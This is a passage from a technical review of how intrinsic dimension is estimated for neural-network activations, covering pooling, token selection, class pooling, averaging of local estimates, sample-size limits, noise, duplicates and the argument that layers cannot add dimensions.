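Pooling can still raise the estimate, since averaging changes which points are close together. For example, an object might move along a line while its shape varies in two other ways. If the movement accounts for nearly all the distance between feature maps, the estimate for the full maps may be close to 1. After averaging, only the variation in shape is left, and the estimate could rise to 2.

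Valeriani and colleagues compared estimates with and without averaging over positions in a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 photographs. Both estimates rose and then fell across the layers, but the estimate was lower with averaging, especially in the early layers. They plot the difference but don't state its size. They attribute it to the network having only 16 channels after the first block, compared with 128 to 512 later. They expect transformers to be less affected because these have at least 512 values per token. More channels raise the limit on the dimension, but averaging can still discard information about position.

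Ansuini and colleagues flattened the full feature maps in their study of image classifiers. However, ResNets average over positions just before the output, so the last hidden layer in their ResNet profiles is averaged and the earlier layers are not. This averaging is part of the network's computation, but some of the final drop in dimension may reflect only the loss of information about position.

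Pooling matters for linear dimension too. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged over positions before computing the participation ratio because they were interested in the variety of features, not where each one appears. When they used full feature maps instead, higher dimension was still associated with better predictions of brain activity, but more weakly. They give this as one reason why Conwell and colleagues found no such relationship. Conwell and colleagues also compared very different architectures, and architecture can affect the participation ratio regardless of what a network has learned.

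### Last token, average token or every token

In a language model, you can represent a text by its last token's activation vector, by the average over all its tokens, or by a separate point for each token. Cheng and colleagues used the last token. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) did the same for multiple-choice questions, where the model produces its answer from the last token. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens, which let them compare proteins of different lengths.

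Averaging tokens can produce a cloud with more dimensions than any single token's cloud. Imagine that each text has two tokens, whose activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their average is the midpoint between them:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha+\cos\beta\\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

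If the angles vary independently, the midpoints fill the disc, so the cloud of averages has dimension 2 even though each token's cloud has dimension 1. If $\beta$ is always 90 degrees ahead of $\alpha$, the midpoints form a smaller circle and the dimension is 1. If the two tokens are always on opposite sides of the circle, every midpoint is at the centre and the dimension is 0. The dimension of the averages therefore depends on how the tokens vary together, so you can't work it out from their separate clouds.

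When the two tokens vary independently, they have two coordinates between them, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their midpoint happens to preserve both, so averaging adds no new information. With more tokens, the average can vary in more ways. If each text had many independent tokens, the averages would approach a Gaussian cloud, which has no curved structure. Their intrinsic dimension would then be the number of linearly independent directions in which the tokens vary.

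Tokens in a real text are not independent because they share a subject and style. Averaging tends to preserve what they share and cancel out what differs between tokens. Valeriani and colleagues' low estimates for proteins come from such averages, so they may not reflect much of what a layer encodes about individual amino acids. It isn't clear how large this effect is, because published estimates for both the last token and the average in the same layer of the same model are hard to find.

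### One prompt or many

When each token is a point, the points can come from one prompt or from many. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate dimension for each of 2,244 texts from the Pile, using its first 1,024 tokens. They tested four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied and used GRIDE with each point's second and fourth nearest neighbours.

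Estimates from the tokens within one prompt peaked in the early to middle layers, as they do for last tokens from many prompts. But they were around 10, while last tokens typically give around 40. Shuffling the text raised the peak for tokens within one prompt, although it lowers the peak for last tokens. The peak grew as the researchers cut the text into smaller blocks before shuffling. Replacing just 10% of the words with random ones, without changing the word order, also raised the estimate.

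Viswanathan and colleagues also made both kinds of cloud with the same model, Llama 3. For the cloud across prompts, they used only the last token of a 20-token window from each of the 2,244 texts. Shuffling the windows lowered the peak, while shuffling a single long text raised it. So the difference from Cheng and colleagues' result doesn't come from a different model or collection of texts. But the two clouds also differed in their number of points and in how much text came before each token. The last token of a window had only 19 tokens before it, while a token in the long text could have up to 1,023.

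Viswanathan and colleagues give conflicting explanations for these results. They say the dimension is low within a normal prompt because its tokens share a meaning, and higher across prompts because last tokens from different texts share little. Yet they suggest that shuffling lowers the dimension across prompts because it leaves the last tokens with even less meaning in common. If less shared meaning raises the dimension, shuffling should raise it both within a prompt and across prompts.

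A cloud of activations from one prompt describes how much they vary over the course of a text, and a cloud of last-token activations from many prompts describes how much they vary between texts. This difference helps explain why studies disagree about whether a higher dimension goes with better predictions. Within OPT, prompts with a higher dimension had higher surprisal, meaning the model predicted them worse (a rank correlation of 0.69 with TwoNN). Cheng and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two across models and text collections. Both results can be true, because a text that is hard to predict can have a high dimension in every model even if better models have higher dimensions overall.

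Analysing one prompt at a time also gives each prompt its own estimate, which you can't get from a single last token. Viswanathan and colleagues used the estimates from all of Llama's layers to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training. Their simple classifier was right for 90 to 94% of prompts in three datasets, while Llama Guard, a model trained for this purpose, was right for 53 to 80%. But in one dataset the harmless texts came from the Pile and the malicious ones from elsewhere, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the source. In another, accuracy was 92% for prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens but only 59 to 68% for shorter ones.

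Some studies combine tokens from many inputs into one cloud. *EVA* (2026) describes a transformer for gene activity in which genes take the place of words. Its analysis uses up to 50,000 gene vectors per layer, drawn from 100 samples. If a gene vector's nearest neighbours are the same gene in other samples, the estimate describes how that gene's vector changes between samples. If they are different genes in the same sample, it describes how genes differ from each other. The same ambiguity arises with text, where a token's neighbours may be the same word in other sentences.

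### Classes measured together or apart

If images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, measuring one class at a time gives an estimate for each manifold. Pooling the classes gives one estimate for the union of the manifolds, and the Hausdorff dimension of that union is the highest dimension among them.

TwoNN doesn't return this maximum. For points on a $d$-dimensional piece, the logarithm of the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ averages $1/d$. Suppose that piece $j$ has dimension $d_j$ and contains a share $p_j$ of the points, and that each point's two nearest neighbours lie on the same piece. With many points, the maximum-likelihood estimate for the whole cloud approaches

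$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j/d_j}$$

The pooled estimate is the harmonic mean of the pieces' dimensions, weighted by the number of points on each piece, so it is closer to the low dimensions than an ordinary average is. It also changes with the number of inputs you take from each class, even though the pieces stay the same. If half the points lie on a curve and half on a nine-dimensional piece, the estimate is 1.8. If only a tenth lie on the curve, it is 5.

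*Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension* (Allegra, Facco and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called Hidalgo for finding such pieces. It models the ratios as a mixture of Pareto distributions, one for each piece. A single ratio could easily come from many different dimensions, so to separate the pieces Hidalgo also assumes that a point's neighbours usually belong to the same piece as the point. In a test with five overlapping clouds of dimension 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, it estimated 0.9, 1.9, 4.2, 4.6 and 8.9. By the formula above, a single estimate for five separate pieces with the same true dimensions and equal numbers of points would be about 2.4.

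In one example, a simulation of a protein folding and unfolding produced 31,000 configurations, each described by 32 angles. Hidalgo divided them into four manifolds, with dimensions of 11.8, 12.9, 13.2 and 22.7. Most of the folded configurations were on the manifold with the highest dimension. Another method for separating manifolds detected only one, with a dimension of 11, so it did not distinguish the folded states from the unfolded ones.

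In image networks, Ansuini and colleagues estimated dimension separately for each class in their layer profiles, but pooled the classes when they correlated last-layer dimension with test error. The pooled sample had only about two images per class, so at least one of an image's two nearest neighbours usually had to come from another class. The pooled estimates therefore probably reflect how the classes are arranged more than variation within a class. The two sets of estimates also differ in sample size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pooling.

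Confusing pooled estimates with single-category ones can lead to a wrong explanation. Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension within single categories and found a value of around ten at the output. They argue that this value is to be expected, since ten yes-or-no coordinates can distinguish $2^{10}$, or 1,024, categories. But each estimate covered only one category, and yes-or-no coordinates add nothing to a continuous dimension.

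Pooling classes doesn't explain the rise in the early layers. The estimate still rose when Schulte and Rügamer measured ImageNet classes one at a time in ResNet-34.

### Averaging local estimates

Levina and Bickel took the arithmetic mean of their estimates at individual points. In 2005 David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the inverses instead and then inverting the result, which gives the harmonic mean:

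$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

If the local estimates are 2 and 50, their arithmetic mean is 26 and their harmonic mean is 3.8. The choice of mean does not affect the true dimension, because the averaging comes after all the measurements.

The harmonic mean follows from maximum likelihood. If every point has the same dimension $d$ and the distance ratios are treated as independent, the ratios from all the points can be combined into one likelihood. This likelihood is highest when $d$ equals the number of logarithms divided by their sum, which is the formula above. TwoNN does the same with two neighbours per point. In the earlier TwoNN example, the ratios 1.1, 1.25, 1.6, 1.05 and 1.4 give local estimates of 10.5, 4.5, 2.1, 20.5 and 3.0. Their harmonic mean is 4.3, the value that TwoNN returned, while their arithmetic mean is 8.1. Half of the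 sum behind the arithmetic mean comes from a single point whose two neighbours are almost equally far away.

The arithmetic mean is too high even when all points have the same dimension. Local estimates vary by chance, and those that are too high raise the mean more than those that are too low reduce it. With $k$ neighbours, the expected value is

$$E[\hat d_k] = \frac{k-1}{k-2}\,d$$

The arithmetic mean of the local estimates exceeds the true dimension on average by 100% with 3 neighbours, 12.5% with 10 and about 1% with 100. With 2 neighbours, the expected value is infinite, so the mean does not converge as points are added. Levina and Bickel's division by $k-2$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours, removes the excess when $k$ is 3 or more.

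This correction doesn't help if the dimension does vary between points. The harmonic mean then mostly reflects the low values, and the arithmetic mean the high ones. An extreme case is GPT-2's embedding table, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, before any layer has processed it. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites an analysis by Robinson and colleagues that estimated a dimension at every token. The median was 389, and the middle half of the values ran from 2 to 531. The arithmetic mean must therefore be at least 230 and the harmonic mean at most 8.

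The choice of mean matters much less when the local estimates are closer together. *Less is More* (2025) averages local TwoNN estimates for the tokens in a collection of dialogues. In the last layer, the median estimate was about 7, and the middle half ranged from about 5.5 to 8. For three points with estimates of 5.5, 7 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 6.8 and the harmonic mean is 6.7.

Researchers currently use both the harmonic and the arithmetic mean. Schulte and Rügamer describe the harmonic mean as the usual choice, but Yu and colleagues used the arithmetic mean in 2026. With their main setting of 100 neighbours, chance variation raises the estimate only slightly, although real differences between points could still matter. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* allows either average. Comparisons of the two on the same hidden layer are hard to find but would be easy to make,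 since both use the same local estimates.

### What to report with an estimate

In addition to the settings listed in the recipe for one layer, a report of a dimension should state:

- **What one point represents.** For images, say whether it is a full feature map or an average over positions, and whether the network itself has already averaged. For text, say whether it is the last token, an average or a single token.
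- **How many points come from each input.** A thousand tokens from one text and one token from each of a thousand texts form very different clouds.
- **Which classes are in the cloud, and how many inputs each has.** If you pooled classes or texts, also give the share of points whose nearest neighbours come from the same class or text.
- **How you combined local estimates.** Name the type of mean and give the median and quartiles of the local values. If you estimated classes or prompts separately, report the range of results as well as the average.

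## How do the number and choice of samples change the estimate?

The estimate depends on how many points you collect and which inputs they come from. Dimension is defined in the limit as distances shrink to zero, but in a finite sample the shortest distance from a point is the distance to its nearest neighbour. In high dimensions this distance is long, and more data barely shortens it.

### Why high dimensions come out too low

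When $N$ points fill a $d$-dimensional region of fixed size, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance requires $2^d$ times as many points, which is 4 times as many on a surface and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions.

Doimo measured the resulting error on 32,000 points spread evenly through cubes of known dimension. For the two-dimensional cube, GRIDE gave 1.97 with neighbours 1 and 2, and 1.98 with neighbours 16 and 32. For the 50-dimensional cube, it gave 34 and 30 with the same two pairs.

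The main cause is the edge of the cube. A ball around a point near the edge extends outside the cube, where there are no points. Distant neighbours are then scarcer than they would be at constant density, so the distance ratios are too large and the estimate is too low. If the cube has sides of length 1, a ball in two dimensions needs a radius of only about 0.003 to hold one neighbour on average, and few points are that close to an edge. In 50 dimensions the radius would have to be about 1.5, which is longer than the side, so every ball extends outside the cube.

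Like a cube, a cloud of activation vectors has a boundary. In tests of TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator, Schulte and Rügamer found that the underestimate grew drastically with the true dimension. They note that earlier demonstrations mostly used low dimensions, where the error looks small.

Sample size affects the highest figures for image networks. Ansuini and colleagues reported peaks of 100 to 120, using TwoNN on only 450 images at a time. In 100 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically less than 1% further away than the first, so the estimate depends on tiny differences in distance. Treating these figures as lower bounds is reasonable if the edge of the data is the only source of error, but some other errors push the estimate up.

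Confidence intervals cover only random sampling error, so they don't reveal systematic bias. Doimo's estimate for a two-dimensional uniform cloud with $k=256$ was $1.930 \pm 0.001$, an interval that lies far from the true value of 2.

### The Eckmann-Ruelle limit

You can calculate the highest correlation dimension that a sample could support. *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1992) gives this limit, which follows from counting the pairs of points in the sample.

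A sample of $N$ points has about $N^2/2$ pairs. Suppose that the share of pairs closer than $r$ grows as $r^d$ over a tenfold range of distances. At the top of the range, the count is at most $N^2/2$. At the bottom it is smaller by a factor of $10^d$, and at least one pair has to be left. So $10^d$ can't exceed $N^2/2$, and if you ignore the factor of 2,

$$d \le 2 \log_{10} N$$

When the largest distance is 10 times the smallest, the estimated dimension can be at most about 6 for 1,000 points and 8 for 10,000. If the largest distance is $R$ times the smallest, the limit for $N$ points is $2\log N/\log R$. A narrower range of distances therefore allows a higher dimension, but gives less evidence that the number of pairs within a given distance follows a power law.

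The practical limit is lower, since you can't measure a slope from a single pair or from the flat top of the curve. With 10,000 points, you might start at a distance that includes a tenth of the pairs, or 5 million, and shrink it until only 100 pairs remain, which is a 50,000-fold drop. If the distance must shrink at least tenfold along the way, the estimated dimension can be at most 4.7.

Levina and Bickel analysed a hand video of 481 frames, for which the limit is 5.4. The slope of 3.9 is below this limit, but the slope of 19.7 is above it and can't hold over more than a 1.9-fold range of distances. That is a better reason to distrust the higher slope than the one they gave.

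The same test applies to Du and Tanaka-Ishii's estimates for language models. The table gives the fewest positions in a text that could support each estimate over a tenfold range.

| Text | Correlation dimension | Positions needed |
|---|---|---|
| English books | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| Article on ontological commitment | 8.3 | 14,000 |
| English books, shuffled | 13.0 | 3.2 million |
| English books, model with random weights | about 80 | $10^{40}$ |

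Any text of a few thousand tokens can show a dimension of around 6.5, which is typical for prose. For the last two rows, a book of 100,000 tokens could show a dimension of 13 over at most a sixfold range of distances, and a dimension of 80 only if the largest distance were about a third longer than the smallest. No text could be long enough to establish a dimension of 80 over a tenfold range, though shuffling and random weights may well raise the slope.

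Nearest-neighbour estimators can give a dimension of 100 from a few hundred points because they don't need a tenfold range of distances. They assume that, between one neighbour and the next, the number of points within a given distance grows as a power of that distance. The user has to test whether this also holds at other distances.

### Noise at short distances and curvature at long ones

Doimo shows the effect of noise with 20,000 points on a flat spiral, which is a curve and so has dimension 1. Each coordinate had a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.001$. When the typical distance to the two nearest neighbours was shorter than $\sigma$, the neighbours surrounded each point and the estimate was 2. When that distance was more than about $10\sigma$, the errors hardly mattered and the estimate was 1.

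The distance at which the estimated dimension changes from 2 to 1 depends on the method. Doimo increased the distances by applying TwoNN to smaller and smaller subsamples, and separately by using more distant neighbours with GRIDE. At $4\sigma$, TwoNN still favoured 2 over 1, because some points had two neighbours within $\sigma$ by chance. GRIDE already favoured 1 at about $3\sigma$, because distances to later neighbours vary less from point to point. On a noisy spiral in three dimensions, GRIDE gave 1.006 at a scale where five other estimators gave between 1.3 and 1.48.

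Errors in individual units add up, so the total error is larger in layers with more units. An independent error of 0.01 in each of 4,096 units moves the activation vector by about 0.64. This matters most for recordings from brains, because a trained network usually gives the same activations each time it receives the same input. In a network, what looks like noise comes mostly from small variations in the input, such as the grain of a photograph, and these count toward the cloud's true dimension. Researchers who want to ignore them have to choose a scale at which they no longer matter, and should say so.

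When the data are noisy, a larger sample can make the estimate worse. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested many methods on shapes of known dimension and found that larger samples didn't improve the results when the points were noisy. For high-dimensional shapes, TwoNN went from underestimating the dimension to overestimating it as the sample grew. Adding points brings nearest neighbours closer together, so noise has more effect on the estimate relative to the shape. At some sample size, the underestimate from having too few points cancels the overestimate from noise, and the result is correct by accident.

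Curvature distorts estimates at long distances. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, a third of them lie within a straight-line distance of 1 from any given point, and all of them lie within a distance of 2. Doubling the distance triples the count, so the estimated dimension is $\log 3/\log 2$, or about 1.6. Doubling the distance again adds no points, which gives an estimate of 0. The dimension of a tightly wound spiral is even harder to estimate, because a large neighbourhood also includes points on the next turn.

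The usual solution is to look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant. Ideally, this range lies above the scale of the noise and below the distances at which curvature and edges matter. Doimo found such a range in 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, where GRIDE stayed at $17.2 \pm 0.5$ while the average neighbour number varied about fourfold. For images of the handwritten digit 1, the estimates ran from 8 at large scales to 13 at small ones, so several answers are defensible.

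Trained networks often resemble the second case. Doimo repeated the analysis of ResNet-152 with 90,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, most steeply in the layers with the highest values. Doimo used neighbours 2 and 4 in every layer to draw a profile across layers, and describes this as a choice made for simplicity. Yu and colleagues also found that estimates for vision models fell steadily as the number of neighbours increased. They suggest that the points form distinct, unevenly spaced clusters, which make the cloud as a whole look low-dimensional at large scales.

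To separate the effect of scale from that of sample size, Yu and colleagues picked one random image for each model and compared results from its 1,000 nearest neighbours with results from 1,000 images drawn from the whole collection. This is a useful control because the two sets have the same number of points but cover very different distances. However, a single starting image may not be typical of the rest of the cloud.

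The estimate can fail to plateau even when the cloud has a definite dimension, as happened with the 50-dimensional cube. An apparent plateau can also be at the wrong value. The cube's estimate fell by only 12% while the neighbour numbers grew sixteenfold, which would look fairly flat on most plots, but it was at least 32% too low throughout.

### Does a stable estimate on fewer inputs prove anything?

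Many researchers test an estimate by repeating it on random subsamples. With fewer points, neighbours are further apart, so a stable estimate is supposed to show that the dimension doesn't depend on scale. This test is weak in high dimensions because keeping one point in $m$ multiplies the distances between neighbours by only $m^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension.

Ansuini and colleagues ran the test on a VGG-16 network with 1,440 computer-generated images of 40 objects. They split the images into up to 20 groups, estimated the dimension in each and averaged the results. The estimates were stable across a wide range of sample sizes. The published curves cover the last four layers they measured, where the dimension was roughly 5 to 12. The table shows how much the distances grow when the sample shrinks from 1,440 images to 90.

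| Dimension | Increase in neighbour distances |
|---|---|
| 5 | 74% |
| 12 | 26% |
| 19 | 16% |
| 100 | 3% |

For the layers with a dimension near 5, this is a modest test of scale invariance. In the fourth pooling layer, an earlier layer with an estimated dimension of about 19, removing 94% of the images would lengthen the distances by only 16%, so a stable estimate would be weak evidence of scale invariance. Doubling the distances at dimension 19 would require keeping only one image in 524,288.

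Subsampling is better at showing that a sample is too small. If the estimate keeps rising as you add points, as it did for Ansuini and colleagues' artificial Gaussian cloud, the sample probably has too few points to estimate a dimension that high.

Subsamples can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. For the object images, the error bars across layers show the spread of 20 estimates, each from a random 90% of the data. Any two of these subsets share about 90% of their images, so the spread is a poor measure of how much the estimate would change with new images.

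### Uneven density, duplicates and hubs

Uneven density can raise or lower nearest-neighbour estimates. The estimate falls near a density peak, because the outer part of a neighbourhood is emptier than the centre, and rises near a dip. Most points lie near peaks, so uneven density usually lowers the overall estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* found larger errors for every method when the points were unevenly spread, and much worse underestimates for high-dimensional spheres and balls. Three of its test shapes were exceptions, probably because the points gathered in a few dense regions and missed the most strongly curved parts.

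A cloud that is much longer in some directions than in others causes a related problem. *HomID* (2025), which proposes a set of artificial test shapes, identifies this anisotropy as a neglected reason why estimators fail. For example, when Ansuini and colleagues added random brightness to images of handwritten digits, the estimate for the raw images dropped from about 13 to 3, although the digits still varied in all the same ways. Images now had to match closely in brightness to be neighbours, and among about 2,000 images there were too few such matches to reveal the other variables.

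Near-duplicates lower the estimate too. If the true dimension is 20, but a tenth of the points have an almost identical copy in the sample, the second neighbour of those points might be 1,000 times as far away as their first. The average logarithm of this ratio across all points then rises from 0.05 to 0.74, and TwoNN's maximum-likelihood estimate falls to 1.4. The version that discards the largest tenth of the ratios would mostly avoid this, but it would fail if a fifth of the points had copies. Photographs taken seconds apart and lightly edited copies of a text can have this effect, and a search for exact duplicates won't find them.

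A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of many others. A tight group of short activation vectors near the centre of a cloud can also act as a hub if the other points are far apart. For many of those other points, the two nearest neighbours are both in the group and almost equally distant, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1 and the estimate is too high. Ansuini and colleagues note that subsampling removes hubs. It usually removes a hub that is a single point, which has a 6% chance of being kept in a sample of 90 points out of 1,440. If the hub is a group of many points, some of them will probably remain.

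The estimate also depends on how broad the collection of inputs is. Doimo estimated the dimension of ResNet-152's output separately for 895 ImageNet categories with 1,300 images each. The values ranged from 13 to 29, with the middle half between 18 and 21. Random sampling error at this sample size is about 3% or less, too small to explain this range. A researcher who studied only one category could have reported 13 or 29. A low value may mean that the chosen inputs vary in few ways, even if the layer could represent many more.

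### When points are too evenly spaced

Points can also be more regular than a random sample. In Mordacq and colleagues' helix test, even spacing made TwoNN diverge. The Levina-Bickel estimator's error is finite. For points spaced 1 apart on a line, the neighbours lie at distances 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, and the formula gives an estimate of 1.38 with 10 neighbours, 1.20 with 20 and 1.05 with 100.

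Using more neighbours brings the estimate closer to 1, but using more points does not. Doubling the number of evenly spaced points on the same curve halves the distances between neighbours, so the ratios of those distances stay the same. Random points on the same helix would give about 1 with either method, so the error comes from the even spacing rather than the shape.

Nearest-neighbour estimates can rise when points are spaced more regularly than chance, even though the cloud has gained no dimensions. This can happen when researchers choose inputs at regular steps, such as an object rotated by 10 degrees at a time. It may also affect the 150 averages that Gurnee and colleagues computed for the number of characters in a line, since there is exactly one for each count. Mordacq and colleagues note that some self-supervised training methods encourage a model to spread its activation vectors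 uniformly, which could have a similar effect if it makes their spacing more regular than chance.

### Successive states of one sequence

When the points come from one sequence, such as the states of a physical system or the tokens of a text, successive points tend to be close together because little time separates them. Their closeness is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the whole cloud.

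Suppose you record 10,000 successive states of a system whose states fill an eight-dimensional region. The calculation behind the Eckmann-Ruelle limit predicts about one pair of states closer together than a tenth of the region's size. But if each state is also that close to the next one, that adds 9,999 pairs. As you reduce $r$, the number of states within $r$ along the path shrinks in proportion to $r$, as it would on any curve, so the slope is near 1 instead of 8.

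In 1986 the physicist James Theiler showed that even random noise can produce a misleadingly low dimension in this way if its successive values are correlated. Theiler's correction is to leave out every pair of points that are fewer than $w$ steps apart:

$$\hat C_w(r) = \frac{2}{(N-w)(N-w+1)} \, \#\{\, i,j : j-i \ge w,\ \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert < r \,\}$$

The window $w$ should be longer than the time over which the sequence stays correlated. This usually excludes few pairs. With 10,000 points and a window of 100, it excludes only 2% of them. The same rule works for nearest-neighbour estimators if they ignore neighbours inside the window.

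Some sequences stay correlated throughout a recording, so no window is long enough. A text can come close to this, since its subject and style may persist from beginning to end. Taking one token from each of many texts avoids the problem. This difference in sampling may also partly explain why Viswanathan and colleagues' estimates were around 10 for tokens within one prompt and around 40 across prompts. Shuffling a prompt breaks the link between adjacent tokens, and it raised the estimate. But shuffling also destroys the meaning, so a more direct test would be to keep the text intact and not count tokens that are close together in it as neighbours.

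### Correcting the participation ratio

The participation ratio, the measure of linear dimension, is also too low in small samples. Here the error is simple enough to correct. Chun and colleagues found that if $\gamma$ is the true participation ratio, the value from $P$ inputs and $Q$ units satisfies, on average,

$$\frac{1}{PR} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

when all three numbers are large and the activation vectors have similar lengths.

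The $1/P$ term is easy to derive. Subtract the mean from the activation vectors and suppose that they all then have length 1. The definition of the participation ratio becomes

$$\frac{1}{PR} = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2$$

which is the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs. For two different inputs this averages $1/\gamma$. But the sum also compares each input with itself, and these $P$ terms all equal 1. Together they add $P/P^2$, or $1/P$. In a layer with a true participation ratio of 100, you would measure about 83 with 483 inputs and only 32 with 48.

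The $1/Q$ term has the same origin. It matters for brain recordings, which capture a small share of the neurons, and much less for a network whose units you can all record.

Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by averaging only over terms in which the inputs and units are all different. They also do this for the terms that come from subtracting the mean, which involve up to four inputs at once. A small error remains because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an exactly unbiased result. In a test with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate was accurate across a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 inputs and 100 units, their formula implies that the uncorrected estimate would be about 29.

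Another test used Llama 3 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, estimates that weren't corrected for small-sample bias were far too low, but they still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, roughly as they should. The corrected estimates showed finer differences between layers that the bias had hidden. So a small sample may be enough to find the layer with the peak, but you can't compare uncorrected estimates from studies with different numbers of inputs.

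Chun and colleagues also apply their correction within a small ball around each point, which turns the participation ratio into an estimate of intrinsic dimension. On noisy artificial data, this estimate was close to the true value, while TwoNN's was much too high. The method removes noise by comparing two recordings of the same inputs. That suits brain data, but a network normally produces identical activations when an input is repeated, so the comparison would not remove small variations that come from the inputs themselves.

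### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

1. Create artificial data of known dimension that match your sample. For example, draw $d$ random numbers per point and pass them through a fixed, smooth random function with as many outputs as the layer has units. Use the same number of points, add noise of a similar size, and run the same estimator for $d$ = 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Then see which true dimensions produce the value you measured. The answer depends on the artificial shape, so try several, including some that are much longer in a few directions. Python's scikit-dimension package, to which Binnie and colleagues added many estimators, lets you run different methods on the same data.

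2. Compare the result with random data that share the activations' simpler properties. Theiler and colleagues (1992), in *The method of surrogate data*, warn that dimension estimates from a finite, noisy series are at best approximate and often wrong. They recommend this kind of comparison for sequences. Ansuini and colleagues' Gaussian cloud with matching covariances does the same job for a layer. If the real and random data give similar estimates, a low value is not evidence of curved structure.

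3. Report scale as a distance. Give the average neighbour distance at the smallest and largest scales you used. A hundredfold change in the number of neighbours sounds impressive, but at dimension 50 the distances change by less than 10%.

4. For a correlation dimension, state the fitting range and calculate the Eckmann-Ruelle limit for it. Exclude neighbours in time, and widen the window until the slope stops changing.

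5. Look at the inputs behind the closest pairs, and count how often each point appears among the two nearest neighbours of others. Remove near-duplicates and the most frequent neighbours, then estimate again.

6. Repeat the estimate on new inputs that don't overlap with the first set, and on a different collection. The first comparison shows how much the result varies by chance, and the second shows how much it depends on the kind of input.

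## Can an estimate that rises from layer to layer be the true dimension?

In most of the networks described so far, the estimated dimension rises over the early layers and then falls. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise. Each layer computes its activation vectors from those of the layer before, and no ordinary layer can increase the dimension of the cloud they form.

Brown and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2022. They attributed it to errors in the estimator, but kept using the estimator because they only needed to compare estimates. Schulte and Rügamer respond that such comparisons can fail too. The estimate rises from one layer to the next but the true dimension cannot, so a higher estimate does not always mean a higher true dimension. The errors are therefore not just a consistent bias.

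### Why a layer can't add dimensions

The argument relies on Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor $L$. Fully connected and convolutional layers multiply their input by fixed weights, so they are Lipschitz. Pooling, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and the usual activation functions, such as ReLU, are also Lipschitz. A chain of Lipschitz maps is Lipschitz too. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 10 and the next by a factor of at most 5, together they stretch them by a factor of at most 50.

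Let $\mu$ be the distribution of activation vectors before a layer and $\nu$ the distribution after it, and suppose the layer sends $x$ to $y$. Every vector within $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $y$, so

$$\nu(B(y, L\rho)) \ge \mu(B(x,\rho))$$

Take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. This is negative when $\rho$ is small, so the inequality changes direction:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho + \log L}$$

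As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ goes to minus infinity while $\log L$ stays the same, so the effect of $L$ vanishes. The left side approaches the pointwise dimension at $y$ and the right side approaches the pointwise dimension at $x$. Therefore $d_\nu(y) \le d_\mu(x)$.

The proof for the Hausdorff dimension is similar. If small pieces cover the original cloud, their images cover the new cloud, and each image is at most $L$ times as wide as the original piece. The Hausdorff total for a power $s$ therefore grows by a factor of at most $L^s$, so if it shrinks to zero for the original cloud, it also shrinks to zero for the new one.

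Neither proof assumes that the cloud is a manifold. If different classes lie on separate manifolds, the result applies to each one. The class-by-class estimates from ResNet-34 rose in the early layers, so they also conflict with the result. Schulte and Rügamer saw the same rise in other convolutional networks.

The theorem doesn't show which estimates are wrong. If the peak values of 100 to 120 in image classifiers are lower bounds, as Ansuini and colleagues treat them, the images must have at least 100 dimensions, and the estimates for the input are far too low. Some independent evidence supports this. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) cites a study that used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The study estimated the dimension of individual handwritten digits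 at 66 to 152, whereas the Levina-Bickel estimator gave about 13 to 14 for the whole collection.

Correcting for underestimation in high dimensions may not remove the rise. Huang and colleagues calibrated their estimator against simulated point clouds of known dimension, then applied it to four convolutional networks. The estimates still rose and fell across the layers, with peaks between 115 and 248. A variant that treats the angles between neighbours differently gave only 17 to 37 for the same peak layers.

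### Do attention layers meet the conditions?

In a transformer's attention layers, each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights depend on the activations. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention is not Lipschitz if activations can be arbitrarily large. For example, a token whose activation vector is zero gives every token equal weight. If you change that vector slightly, the weights shift and the average moves. Attention can stretch this small change by any factor if the other tokens are spread out enough.

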